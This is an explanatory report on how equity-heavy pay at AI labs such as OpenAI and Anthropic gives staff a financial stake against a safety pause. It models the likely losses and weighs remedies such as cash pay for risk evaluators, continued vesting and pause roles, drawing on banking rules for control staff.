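# Pay designs meant to leave AI lab staff indifferent to a safety pause

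## How AI lab staff are paid and what a pause would cost them

In a safety pause, an AI company temporarily stops training or releasing more capable models for safety reasons. The effect on employees' pay matters most at OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay their staff largely in equity, meaning company shares or rights to receive them. A lab that stopped work for months would probably lose value, so its employees, including the people best placed to spot a danger, have a financial interest in continuing the work. Critics of this arrangement have suggested paying risk staff in cash, continuing pay and vesting through a pause, paying bonuses only if a pause happens, and insuring staff against the loss. Each design aims to make employees indifferent, meaning that their pay and holdings would be worth the same whether or not the lab pauses. How much money that would take depends on the details of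 Silicon Valley pay.

### Salary, shares and the ways of selling them

Researchers and engineers at AI labs get a cash salary, which doesn't depend on the share price, and a grant of shares or options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). The grant vests, meaning the employee earns it in instalments, usually monthly over about four years. A share grant worth $2.4 million at signing therefore yields about $50,000 of shares a month if the share price doesn't change, and someone who leaves after two years keeps only half. Many companies add a cliff, an initial period during which nothing vests, so that people who leave early get no shares.

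Staff have to sell their vested shares to get cash for them. At a listed company they can sell on the exchange, within the company's trading rules, but at a private company they mostly have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale of some of their shares to investors or to the company. The company chooses when to hold one and how much each person may sell. After a private company lists, insiders usually may not sell for a set period, called a lock-up.

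These selling rules matter because a pause can cost employees money only on shares they still hold. They can also cause a loss that would not show up in a lab's valuation. If a private lab paused, it might cancel its next tender offer, leaving staff with shares that are still valued highly but have no buyer.

### OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026

OpenAI gives out more equity per employee than any large technology startup before it. TechSpot, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis of figures OpenAI had shown to investors, put the 2025 average at roughly $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000, or about $6 billion in total. The Journal found that this average was 34 times the usual level at 18 other big technology companies before they went public. OpenAI's stock pay was projected to equal 46% of its 2025 revenue, compared with about 6% at a typical company just before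 going public. The $1.5 million is a mean, which a few very large packages can raise, so the typical employee very likely gets much less.

Competition for staff explains much of how AI labs pay. Meta hired more than 20 people away from OpenAI in 2025, and OpenAI responded that August with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. It also abolished its six-month vesting cliff, so new employees' shares begin to vest immediately.

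OpenAI's shares do not trade on any exchange, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, has put off a listing until 2027, so for now its staff depend on tender offers to sell their shares. New investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Its valuation in March was $852 billion. OpenAI had hoped for $1.4 trillion in November but cut its plans after a sell-off in listed AI companies, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting.

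Anthropic's shares, by contrast, have traded on the Nasdaq under the ticker ANT since 19 November 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Anthropic sold them at $83. They opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99 that day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and have fluctuated since. By 3 December they were at $122.14, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

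AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's value at listing as $1.5 trillion, but at $83 each, the 13.4 billion shares outstanding were worth only about $1.1 trillion. The larger figure presumably includes shares that Anthropic still owes to holders of options and stock units, many of whom are its staff.

Most of that staff wealth is still under lock-up. Non-founder directors and officers, and current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading, with a cap of 10% of the group's locked-up securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Further releases, for all holders, not only staff, follow on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. A much larger release of 1.7 billion shares comes just after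 the company's annual results, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and the rest are released gradually over the following year.

Those terms allow a rough estimate of what the whole group has at stake. If 316 million shares are the full 10%, the group holds about 3.2 billion, worth some $380 billion at early-December prices before subtracting what option holders must pay to exercise. A 40% fall would cost its members around $150 billion between them. (Anthropic also planned a special Class E share for employees. It carries a vote on a few matters and no economic rights, so a pause could not reduce its value.)

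### Kinds of pause

A pause's effect on the share price depends on what stops. In a release-only pause, the lab keeps training and paying for computing power while it sells older models. Customers may switch to rivals, but the lab still owns the newer model and may release it later, so investors could reasonably treat the pause as a delay. In a training-only pause, the lab keeps releasing models it has already built and spends less, but a gap in its products appears some months later. If both stop, the lab has no new products to sell and none in development.

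In late 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating options that ranged from keeping future frontier models for internal use only to not training new ones at all, according to an Axios report relayed in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026).

It also matters whether one lab pauses or all of them do. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, argued in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other model developers could use the time to close the gap. On that view, a lab that pauses alone loses its lead as well as time. An industry-wide pause would avoid most of that loss and save the labs money on computing, though investors might still mark down the whole sector. No general pause had been agreed by August, but Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier as "sort of paused" that month and said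 a White House plan to vet models before wide release could have a similar effect.

The length of a pause also affects how much employees could lose if their shares stop vesting. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted two weeks or less. In a pause that short, an employee who vests $50,000 a month would miss at most $25,000. A pause longer than the time left on a grant would put all of its unvested shares at risk.

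### What prices did after the September 2026 statements

Nobody has yet observed what a long pause does to a lab's share price. The nearest evidence is how the stock market moved after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on Saturday, September 12, 2026, arguing that developers should slow the advance of their models to deal with emerging safety risks. Altman publicly agreed. On Monday the S&P 500 closed down 0.48%, the Nasdaq Composite 0.56% and the technology sector 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

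Chipmakers' shares fell the most. *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) reports that Nvidia closed 3.3% lower, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, recorded morning gains of between 1.4% and 2% at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the biggest buyers of those chips. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split by saying that chipmakers depend on other companies' spending, whereas the cloud companies could stop building data centres, keep using the ones they have, and save the money.

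This is thin evidence about a pause. Oil prices and bond yields were climbing on the same Monday and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, so the whole movement cannot be attributed to the essay. Luria also doubted that any slowdown was under way, since no lab had announced a halt to training. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies of most interest, were not publicly traded at the time.

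Private valuations are harder to interpret. In early October, about three weeks after the essay, investors were discussing a value of $2 trillion for Anthropic. That fell to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index dropped 6.4% in one day in November, according to *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion as Major Investors Balk* (2026), a digest of Bloomberg's reporting. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*, likewise traced the October doubts to slower revenue growth. None of these explanations involves the slowdown statements. Without a comparable figure from early September, these valuations cannot prove that the statements did no damage, but talk of $2 trillion so soon afterwards makes a large loss seem unlikely.

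Customers reacted, but the size of the reaction is unknown. In *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, Hornstein reported unease among startups that buy from the two labs, which falls short of cancelled contracts, and thought the effect on the labs' listings was unclear.

### The pause loss

The pause loss is the money an employee loses because a pause happens, measured against a stated baseline of what would have happened without one. With the pre-pause share price as the baseline, it is

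L = d(S + U) + (1 − d)F

S is the value of the vested shares the employee still holds, and U is the value of the unvested ones. F is the part of U that would have vested during the pause and that the employee forfeits. All three are measured at the pre-pause price, and d is the fractional fall in that price, so d = 0.4 means a 40% fall.

Before the pause, the employee has S + U. Afterwards, the employee has forfeited F and the rest has lost the fraction d of its value, leaving (1 − d)(S + U − F). Subtracting this from S + U gives the expression above. The factor (1 − d) on F avoids double counting, because the forfeited shares had already lost the fraction d of their value and forfeiting them costs the employee only what was left.

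A hypothetical lab employee has a salary of $400,000 and a grant of $2.4 million over four years. Half the grant has vested and the employee has sold none of it, so S and U are $1.2 million each. The lab pauses for 12 months and its share price falls by 40%. If vesting continues, F is zero and the loss is 0.4 × $2.4 million, or $960,000. If the employee forfeits a year's vesting, F is $600,000 and the loss rises by 0.6 × $600,000, to $1.32 million. These losses equal 2.4 and 3.3 years of salary.

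The formula leaves out salary, on the assumption that the lab keeps paying it. If the lab laid the employee off, the employee would also lose the whole unvested half, so F would equal U and the loss would rise to $1.68 million, plus lost salary for any months without work. If the employee had instead sold the vested half in a tender offer before the pause, S would be zero, and the loss would drop to $480,000 as long as vesting continued.

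Some real contracts would need extra terms to cover stock options and frozen vesting. When the share price falls, options lose a larger fraction of their value than shares do. If a share trades at $100, exercising an option to buy it at $50 yields $50. If the price falls 40%, to $60, exercising the option yields only $10, an 80% drop. A lab might also freeze vesting for a year and then restart it. The employee would forfeit no shares but would have to work an extra year to collect them.

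The 40% is an assumption that nothing in September 2026 supports or refutes, but it is not outlandish. Anthropic's shares fell 36% without a pause, from $114.99 on their first day to $73.85 the following week. The second price comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and as that title suggests, the shares soon recovered. Shares do not always recover. Pau noted in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, had fallen sharply in the six months after its listing, to the cost of staff who kept theirs. Each further ten points on d costs the illustrative employee $240,000 if vesting continues.

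The choice of baseline is a bigger source of disagreement about the loss. Suppose staff had expected the share price to double without a pause. The employee would have expected $4.8 million and ends up with $1.44 million, a loss of $3.36 million. If staff expected the price to rise by a fraction g, the loss grows by g(S + U).

| Baseline | Vesting during the pause | Worth without a pause | Worth after it | Loss |
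|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-pause price | Continues | $2.40m | $1.44m | $0.96m |
| Pre-pause price | One year forfeited | $2.40m | $1.08m | $1.32m |
| Price doubles | Continues | $4.80m | $1.44m | $3.36m |
| Price doubles | One year forfeited | $4.80m | $1.08m | $3.72m |

Expecting a doubling is optimistic but not absurd. OpenAI's valuation rose by nearly half between March and November 2026, and the investment bank Needham's first price target for Anthropic was $150 a share, 81% above the offer price.

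There is still a good argument for the lower baseline. The price of a listed share already reflects investors' expectations of growth. An employee who expects the price to double is betting that the market is wrong, and a lab has no obvious duty to insure that bet. The pre-pause price is also easy to look up, at least at Anthropic. OpenAI would have to use the price from its last funding round or tender offer, which may be months old. But if the aim is to change how staff feel about a pause, their own expectations matter, and people who join an AI lab and keep their shares are probably more optimistic than the average investor. Compensation of $960,000 would leave such an employee $2.4 million short of the amount that would make them indifferent to a pause.

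The baseline can also fall. A lab that presses on with a dangerous model may cause an accident, which would hurt the share price too. Suppose, again for illustration, that an accident would cut the price by 60% and that the price would otherwise hold steady. The employee is better off financially with the pause only if the chance of an accident is above two in three. Someone could think an accident quite likely, say one in three, and still lose money by stopping the work.

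### Whose money might matter

A lab has thousands of employees who own shares, and most of them have no say in whether it pauses. Equity could plausibly affect the outcome through the people who judge risk, those who could quit and those who decide whether to pause.

A risk evaluator is an employee whose findings inform decisions about whether to train, release or stop a model. Changing evaluators' pay would be cheap because there are few of them. The worry is that an evaluator with a million dollars at stake might judge an ambiguous test result a little more favourably.

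Researchers and engineers who could quit have a different kind of influence, because a lab cannot easily replace them. Equity makes it expensive for them to resign in protest, since the illustrative employee would forfeit the unvested half of the grant, worth $1.2 million before any pause. Once a pause begins and the share price has fallen by 40%, those shares are worth $720,000, so a rival that is still training models has less to match. A lab's leaders may hesitate to pause because they fear losing staff to such rivals.

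Executives, founders and the board decide whether to pause. They may hold far more equity than any evaluator, and a pay design that covered only junior staff would leave their stake unchanged. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But this financial independence does not extend to the directors, since non-founder directors are among the insiders whose shares the lock-up covers.

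## The case for paying risk evaluators in cash

The simplest way to remove the financial stake of the people who judge risk is to pay them in cash instead of shares. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* made this case in September 2024, in a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. It argued that almost everyone whose job is to sound the alarm holds equity, and so would lose a lot of money by sounding it.

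The conflict matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model behaves badly in 3 of 200 test runs. Someone has to decide whether the fault lies in the test or the model, how many more runs to do before the release date, and how strongly to word the summary. An evaluator who would lose $960,000 in a pause has a reason to lean towards the reassuring answer each time, perhaps without noticing. Experiments are needed to show how much shares sway such judgements. Whatever they show, cash pay has the advantage that a board member or regulator can check it by reading a contract, whereas they cannot see whether an evaluator is biased.

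In the comments under the post, one commenter distinguished between evaluators who fail to raise an alarm and companies that ignore one. Cash pay helps only with the first problem. The same commenter reported the strongest objection, that a warning is more believable when it costs the speaker money, but still concluded that labs should pay evaluators in cash. Another replied that in a well-run company the evaluator would estimate the risk and the company would then take steps it had fixed in advance, so the evaluator's personal sacrifice should make no difference. The first agreed, but doubted that any lab worked that way. The strongest version of the proposal is therefore that evaluators should not lose money by raising an alarm, and that companies should listen without requiring such a loss.

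Cash pay would also make it cheaper to resign in protest. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, gave up equity to leave. Someone on cash pay also loses future income by resigning, but a new employer can match a salary much more easily than unvested shares that have tripled in value since the grant.

### How banks pay their risk staff

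A bank's risk-control staff check the traders and lenders who make its profits. If their bonuses rise with those profits, they gain by letting a risky deal through. After the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Forum (now the Financial Stability Board) called on large financial firms, in its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), to pay control staff independently of the business areas they oversee and in line with their key role in the firm. The forum warned that low pay would leave a firm with weaker risk staff and undermine their authority. A lab that took away evaluators' shares without replacing them with other pay would have the same problem.

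The European Union added a similar requirement to its banking law in 2013. Banks there must pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of the results of the businesses they check. The board or its pay committee must also directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve (2011) reviewed how large banks had applied comparable guidance and found that they had completed much of the work on control staff. Most banks judged their risk staff on the quality of their oversight. Where conflicts had remained, some had moved these staff from the bonus pools of the businesses they checked into separate pools. But some banks still paid junior risk staff who sat inside a business line from that line's bonus pool, which the Federal Reserve accepted only where their work did not affect decisions about risk or pay.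 Some also let reviews by colleagues in the business lines influence risk staff's bonuses.

The review covered how banks paid people but didn't measure whether risk staff stopped more bad deals as a result. It is good evidence that a large firm can run such a scheme, but weak evidence that the scheme makes the firm safer.

Bank rules also stop short of the 2024 post's proposal, because they separate control staff's pay from the business line's results but leave it tied to the bank as a whole. EU law even requires larger banks to pay at least half of any sizeable bonus in shares or other instruments linked to the bank's financial health. This applies to managers of control functions as well as senior executives. The Federal Reserve thought a link to firmwide results was usually too weak to create a serious conflict, since one risk officer's decisions hardly affect a whole bank's profits.

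That reasoning doesn't carry over well to an AI lab. A big bank has many businesses, and a risk officer who blocks one trade barely moves the share price. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on one business, building models and selling access to them, and an evaluator's finding could stop it. For their evaluators, company shares are much closer to a bonus tied to the business they check. The principle behind the bank rules therefore supports cash pay at a lab, even though the rules don't require it.

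Two papers on outside checks of AI labs already take a similar position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the audited company and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators working inside a lab avoid payments that depend on the assessment's outcome. Shares in the lab are close to such a payment. It is odd to hold visiting evaluators to this standard but not the lab's own staff, who usually have more access and more influence over a decision to pause.

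### Who counts as an evaluator

One commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* remarked that the change looks easy to make, so people can learn something about a lab from whether it does so. That is fair for new employees, whose contracts the lab has yet to write. For existing staff, the lab would have to settle several points the post left open, starting with whom the rule covers.

The earlier definition of a risk evaluator covers people who design and run tests for dangerous abilities, red-teamers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, researchers who report on whether it deceives its users, and managers who edit their reports. It probably excludes someone who studies alignment methods in general and whose work is never used in a release decision. A workable test is whether the person wrote, changed or approved anything in the file the decision-makers read.

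Some banks used simpler tests that counted only employees who could commit at least $1 billion of the bank's capital or who earned above a set amount. The Federal Reserve found that such thresholds tended to miss people who strongly influence risk without making the final decision, a group that includes most evaluators at an AI lab. The thresholds also missed groups whose combined influence on risk is large even though each member's is small. The bank guidance therefore covers senior executives, individuals who can take or influence large risks, and groups of similarly paid staff who can do so collectively. Many of the largest banks ended up with thousands or tens of thousands of covered employees.

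A lab that copied the bank definition could cover most of its technical staff, since the engineers who train a model influence its risks. Some commenters on the 2024 post wanted this. One would have felt more comfortable if no technical or policy employee held shares, because more people would then look at the evidence without a financial stake, but worried about the expense.

The group is much smaller if it includes only people whose job is safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed from rough staffing figures that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Two hundred evaluators is therefore a high estimate of one lab's dedicated safety staff. Adding the researchers and managers who influence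 the evaluators' findings would bring the total to roughly 1,000.

### Turning shares into cash

A new evaluator has no existing grant to convert. The contract promises $50,000 a month on top of salary instead of a $2.4 million grant over four years.

Paying risk evaluators in cash removes their financial stake in the lab only if the amount doesn't depend on the share price. To convert an evaluator's existing share grant to cash, the lab therefore has to fix the conversion price before any pause. If it instead paid the value of each batch of shares on the day it vested, the evaluator would never own a share, but a 40% fall in the share price would still cut each payment by 40%.

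The payout could depend heavily on the date chosen. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and slipped towards $1 trillion soon afterwards, as Nolan reported, before recovering. An evaluator with 10,000 unvested shares would have received about $1.15 million at the first day's high of $114.99, $740,000 at the following week's $73.85 and $1.22 million on 3 December. Using an average price over a month or more would make the payout depend less on luck.

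A private company may have no recent share price to use when converting an evaluator's shares to cash. An OpenAI evaluator whose shares were converted in October 2026 at the March price would have received roughly a third less than the November valuation implied. The gap per share would be somewhat smaller if the company issued new shares between March and November. An independent valuation, or a promise to correct the amount after the next funding round, would solve this, though the promise would leave the evaluator exposed to the share price until that round closed.

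Options also need a formula. An option is worth more than it would yield if exercised today, because its holder can wait for the price to rise, so a lab that paid only today's yield would underpay.

Evaluators should not choose when their equity converts to cash. They see test results before investors do, and if they could pick the date, they would be tempted to cash out just before reporting something alarming. Setting the same date for everyone months in advance avoids this.

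### Keeping pay level with colleagues

An evaluator paid in cash gives up the chance that the shares will multiply in value. Suppose the evaluator receives $2.4 million in cash over four years and a colleague receives $2.4 million in shares. If the share price doubles soon after the grant and stays there, the colleague ends up with $4.8 million. If it falls by 40%, the colleague ends up with $1.44 million, and the evaluator gets $2.4 million in either case.

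Many employees are more optimistic about the shares than the market is, so they would dispute that this is already fair, even though the shares were worth $2.4 million when the lab granted them and an evaluator who wants growth can invest the cash elsewhere. A lab that ignored their view would find it harder to recruit evaluators than engineers, and safety work would become the worse-paid career for anyone who could do either. The people most willing to take cash would also include those with the least faith in the company, and their colleagues might then discount their warnings.

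Topping up evaluators' pay whenever colleagues' shares rise would close the gap, but it would also give evaluators a stake in the share price again, because they would lose the top-up in a pause. A fixed premium avoids that problem. With a premium of 25%, the evaluator would receive $750,000 a year, or $3 million over the four years, and would earn more than the colleague unless the shares gained more than 25%. Nobody can know the right premium in advance, and a lab whose share price is rising fast would probably have to raise it for new hires.

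A commenter on the 2024 post suggested the opposite approach of paying evaluators nothing until they proved a danger, then giving them a huge prize. Others replied that only people with other income could take such a job. An unpaid evaluator who ran short of money would also be easier to influence, and might well be getting paid by someone else.

The Financial Stability Forum reported that people in the financial industry were pessimistic about any change in pay that was not industry-wide and global, because competition for staff would eventually force a firm that acted alone back to common practice. Acting alone is easier for an AI lab if it changes the pay of only 200 people and pays them well. But if rivals still offer shares during a boom, the lab will have to keep spending to retain its evaluators.

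### Shares the evaluator already owns

The 2024 post discussed how companies pay people but did not address the shares that long-serving staff already hold. Changing the pay contract solves only part of the problem for these staff. The illustrative employee has $1.2 million in vested shares and $1.2 million in unvested shares. If the lab converts the unvested half to cash and keeps paying it through a pause, a 40% fall in the share price still costs the employee 0.4 × $1.2 million, or $480,000. That is half the original loss and more than a year's salary.

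| What the lab changes | Vested shares held | Unvested shares | Pause loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.2m | $1.2m | $960,000 |
| Future grants only | $1.2m | $1.2m | $960,000 |
| Unvested shares become cash | $1.2m | None | $480,000 |
| Unvested shares become cash and vested shares are sold | None | None | $0 |

Early employees have a much larger leftover stake. Someone whose vested shares have grown to $12 million would lose $4.8 million in the same pause, and converting the rest of an ordinary grant to cash would do little to reduce that loss. The most experienced evaluators, whose opinions have the most influence, are likely to be in this position.

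A lab that wanted its evaluators to be fully indifferent to a pause would have to get them to sell their vested shares. Anthropic's staff can increasingly do so on the Nasdaq as the lock-up expires. OpenAI's staff would need a tender offer, which the company could hold for evaluators alone. Many evaluators would owe tax sooner if they sold, and the lab might have to compensate them for that.

Putting the proceeds into a rival lab's shares would create a new conflict, because a pause at the evaluator's own lab might make the rival more valuable. An index fund is much safer. The S&P 500 fell 0.48% on the Monday after Amodei's September essay, so even if the essay caused the whole fall, it would have cost an evaluator with $1.2 million in a fund tracking the index less than $6,000.

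Pledging shares to charity is a weaker remedy than selling them. An employee who has pledged shares no longer stands to get rich from them, but still wants the charity to receive as much as possible, and so still loses something if a pause lowers their value.

A cheaper compromise would follow the recommendation for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The few people who lead an evaluation would have to sell their equity, and everyone else would disclose theirs. Some conflicts of interest would remain, but the decision-makers would know about them.

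### Changing jobs inside the lab

People move between safety work and other teams, and each move changes how they should be paid. One commenter on the 2024 post noted that the rule would make it harder both to take an evaluator's job and to leave one. An engineer with a large unvested grant might refuse to join an evaluation team if it meant swapping shares for cash just before an expected rise in the share price.

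Moving staff out of evaluation jobs needs more care than moving them in, because a promise of future shares can create a stake today. Suppose an evaluator is promised 20,000 shares on joining a product team next year. At $120 a share, the promise is worth $2.4 million, and a pause that cuts the price by 40% costs the evaluator $960,000. If the lab instead promises $2.4 million of shares at the price on the day of the move, an earlier pause costs the evaluator nothing. It might even help, since the evaluator would get more shares at a low price and gain if the price recovered.

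A waiting period between an evaluator's last decision and the first new grant would weaken both incentives. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such cooling-off periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, and a lab could adapt the idea for transfers between its own teams. If the period were six months, the lab would have to keep paying the cash supplement for all six, or evaluators would lose money by changing jobs.

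### What it would cost

The illustrative grant vests at $600,000 a year, so a lab would need to pay each evaluator that much more in cash annually. This comes to $120 million a year for 200 evaluators and $600 million for 1,000. Buying out vested shares would add a one-off $1.2 million for each evaluator in the illustrative employee's position.

| Evaluators covered | Extra cash per year | One-off purchase of vested shares |
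|---|---|---|
| 200 | $120 million | $240 million |
| 1,000 | $600 million | $1.2 billion |

One commenter on the 2024 post wrote that large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 of them with cash would take an extra $600 million a year. Another replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. A third thought OpenAI could almost certainly raise another $600 million if it wanted to, although it was reportedly losing $5 billion a year at the time.

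The labs have grown so much since then that the question of whether they can afford this is mostly settled. Covering 1,000 people would cost $600 million, a tenth of the roughly $6 billion in equity OpenAI gave out in 2025 and less than 0.05% of the company's value at its November 2026 valuation.

Those figures also overstate the expense, because the lab keeps the shares it would otherwise have given to evaluators. It can sell them to investors and use the money to pay the evaluators. At a fair price, its existing owners end up with the same fraction of the company as if the evaluators had received the shares. Buying out vested shares has no net cost to the lab either, because either outside investors pay for them or the lab gets shares worth what it paid. The remaining expenses are the premium for lost growth, any tax compensation and the work of running the scheme. At 25%, the premium would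 come to $30 million a year for 200 people and $150 million for 1,000.

Covering 1,000 people at OpenAI's average 2025 equity grant of $1.5 million would push the bill up to $1.5 billion a year. The bill could also rise because senior evaluators hold far more old stock than the illustrative employee does. The lab would still have to find the cash every month during a pause, when investors might be reluctant to buy its shares, but for 200 people the sums are small compared with what a lab spends on computing.

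### Ways round the rule

A lab could follow a cash rule and still defeat its purpose, sometimes without meaning to. It might call a dozen people risk evaluators and everyone else who runs the tests research engineers. Defining risk evaluators by who contributed to the decision file makes this harder. Publishing the number of people covered each year also helps, since outsiders would notice if the count stayed at twelve while the company doubled in size.

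A more serious problem is that a lab can move the decision to people who hold shares. Evaluators paid entirely in cash could write a frank report, and a vice-president with $50 million in shares could then summarise it for the board as inconclusive without breaking the rule. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators retain full editorial control over their findings. A similar right for staff to send their report to the board unedited would protect the report, but it would not change who makes the decision. Unless the cash rule also covers the executives and directors who decide, they will weigh an honest warning against their own shares.

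Cash pay can also give evaluators a financial stake in avoiding a pause. A bonus that depends on revenue, or on a model launching by a certain date, would shrink in a pause, as equity does, yet a lab could pay it while truthfully reporting that its evaluators hold no equity. Annual reviews can have a similar effect if the managers of a delayed product help score the evaluator who delayed it. Labs can address the first problem with separate bonus pools like those banks created, and the second by keeping product managers out of evaluators' reviews.

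Evaluators paid in cash could undo the rule by buying shares in their lab. Since Anthropic's listing, its staff can try to do this through a brokerage account, and a spouse's shares give a household nearly the same stake as the employee's own. The lab would need to ban such purchases by evaluators and their households, and require them to report their holdings. EU banking law already restricts employees' private trading for the opposite purpose, to keep them exposed to risk. Senior bank staff must promise not to hedge away the risk built into their pay.

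Shares granted as a reward for leaving the role are harder to police, because they need not appear in any contract. If three former evaluators in a row received unusually large grants on joining a product team, the fourth would suspect that calling for a pause could reduce their own grant, and might hesitate to do so. Setting transfer grants by a published scale, with no discretion for the new manager, would remove most of that suspicion.

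A lab may also hire people who already own its shares, such as former employees returning from an outside evaluation group. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many frontier AI experts hold equity in the companies they might assess, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls a blanket ban on people with past ties to a developer impractical and undesirable. A listed company could require new evaluators to sell their shares on arrival. At a private company, a new evaluator may have to wait months for a tender offer, and until then the lab would have to keep that person away from release decisions or accept and disclose the conflict.

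## The case for continuing pay and vesting through a pause

Paying risk evaluators in cash does not help the much larger group of researchers and engineers who make the models more capable, often called capabilities staff. In a pause, they would lose money and the work they joined the lab to do. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on LessWrong, argued that labs will avoid pausing unless they plan for how these people will react. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match humans at most intellectual work.) The post proposed keeping staff paid and occupied until the pause ends.

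### The staff-retention argument

If a lab paused suddenly, work on its most advanced models would stop and managers would have to move many senior people into other roles. Some staff would have little to do, and some might lose their jobs. Those who objected could fight the decision inside the company or leave for a lab that was still training models.

Capabilities staff are well placed to resist a pause or leave for a rival. Many have high status and long-standing connections that would help them rally colleagues, and their inside knowledge would speed up a rival's work. Leaders who expect this have a strong reason never to pause. If they pause anyway, departing staff make the labs that haven't paused more capable and bring them closer to the danger that prompted the pause.

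The post was partly a response to the 2023 OpenAI staff revolt, and its author thought an overnight pause could cause a backlash as large. The author admitted knowing almost nothing about how labs govern themselves, and assumed they had no real plans for a pause. A commenter, apparently from Anthropic, replied that the company's safety policy committed it to plan for one.

Researchers move readily between labs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki figures reported by Fortune (2026). DeepMind went from adding roughly 12 people in these roles for each one who left to adding about two. Zeki's researchers noted that the decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing research, which may have made the lab less attractive. If restrictions on publishing can drive researchers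 away, a ban on training new models could drive away many more.

Money doesn't always keep the most sought-after people either. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), and part of Shazeer's start-up team. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

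On the other hand, many staff want the option of slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. An early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026), based on LinkedIn headcounts, put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. These percentages are a minimum for support, since people who didn't sign may still agree.

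But the statement also described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Someone could sign it and still leave if their own lab paused while the others carried on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown may be necessary but that no lab can risk starting one alone. The retention problem is therefore worst when one lab pauses alone, because in an industry-wide pause unhappy staff would have few rival labs to join.

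One commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that retaining staff would achieve much, because a paused lab would spend its savings on idle staff while competitors moved ahead. The commenter also argued that skilled researchers are scarce mainly because few people have had access to large computing clusters, so the market would train more, and that AI might eventually replace much of their work. These objections weaken the case for paying people through a pause of many years, but they matter less over a few months, when a rival could not easily replace a senior researcher's experience.

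### Early warning, other work and paid leave

The post recommended giving staff notice. A lab could run an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on whether a pause will happen, and warn staff if a pause became likely within a year. Staff would have time to plan, but also to look for another job. Anthropic is now a listed company, so such a warning could move its share price. The company would probably have to publish the warning or bar staff from trading until it did.

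A warning also makes it harder to compensate staff for a fall in the share price. If the price drops by 30% when the warning leaks and by a further 10 points when the pause begins, a contract that measures the fall from the last day before the pause would leave most of the loss uncompensated. The contract should instead use an average price from before the warning.

The post also suggested keeping an up-to-date restructuring plan, so that fewer people would be without a role when work stopped. A commenter proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a research project or team to join if the lab paused. The commenter doubted that a large company could switch its work within days, and thought detailed planning would be hard because the work needed would depend on what had caused the pause.

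Another replied that software companies reorganise often. People who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before, and the relatively few researchers could probably come up with safety projects. A third thought a lab that already had a large share of its staff working on safety could gradually move the rest into that work. Pause roles have a financial advantage over paid leave because the lab gets useful work for the salaries it pays.

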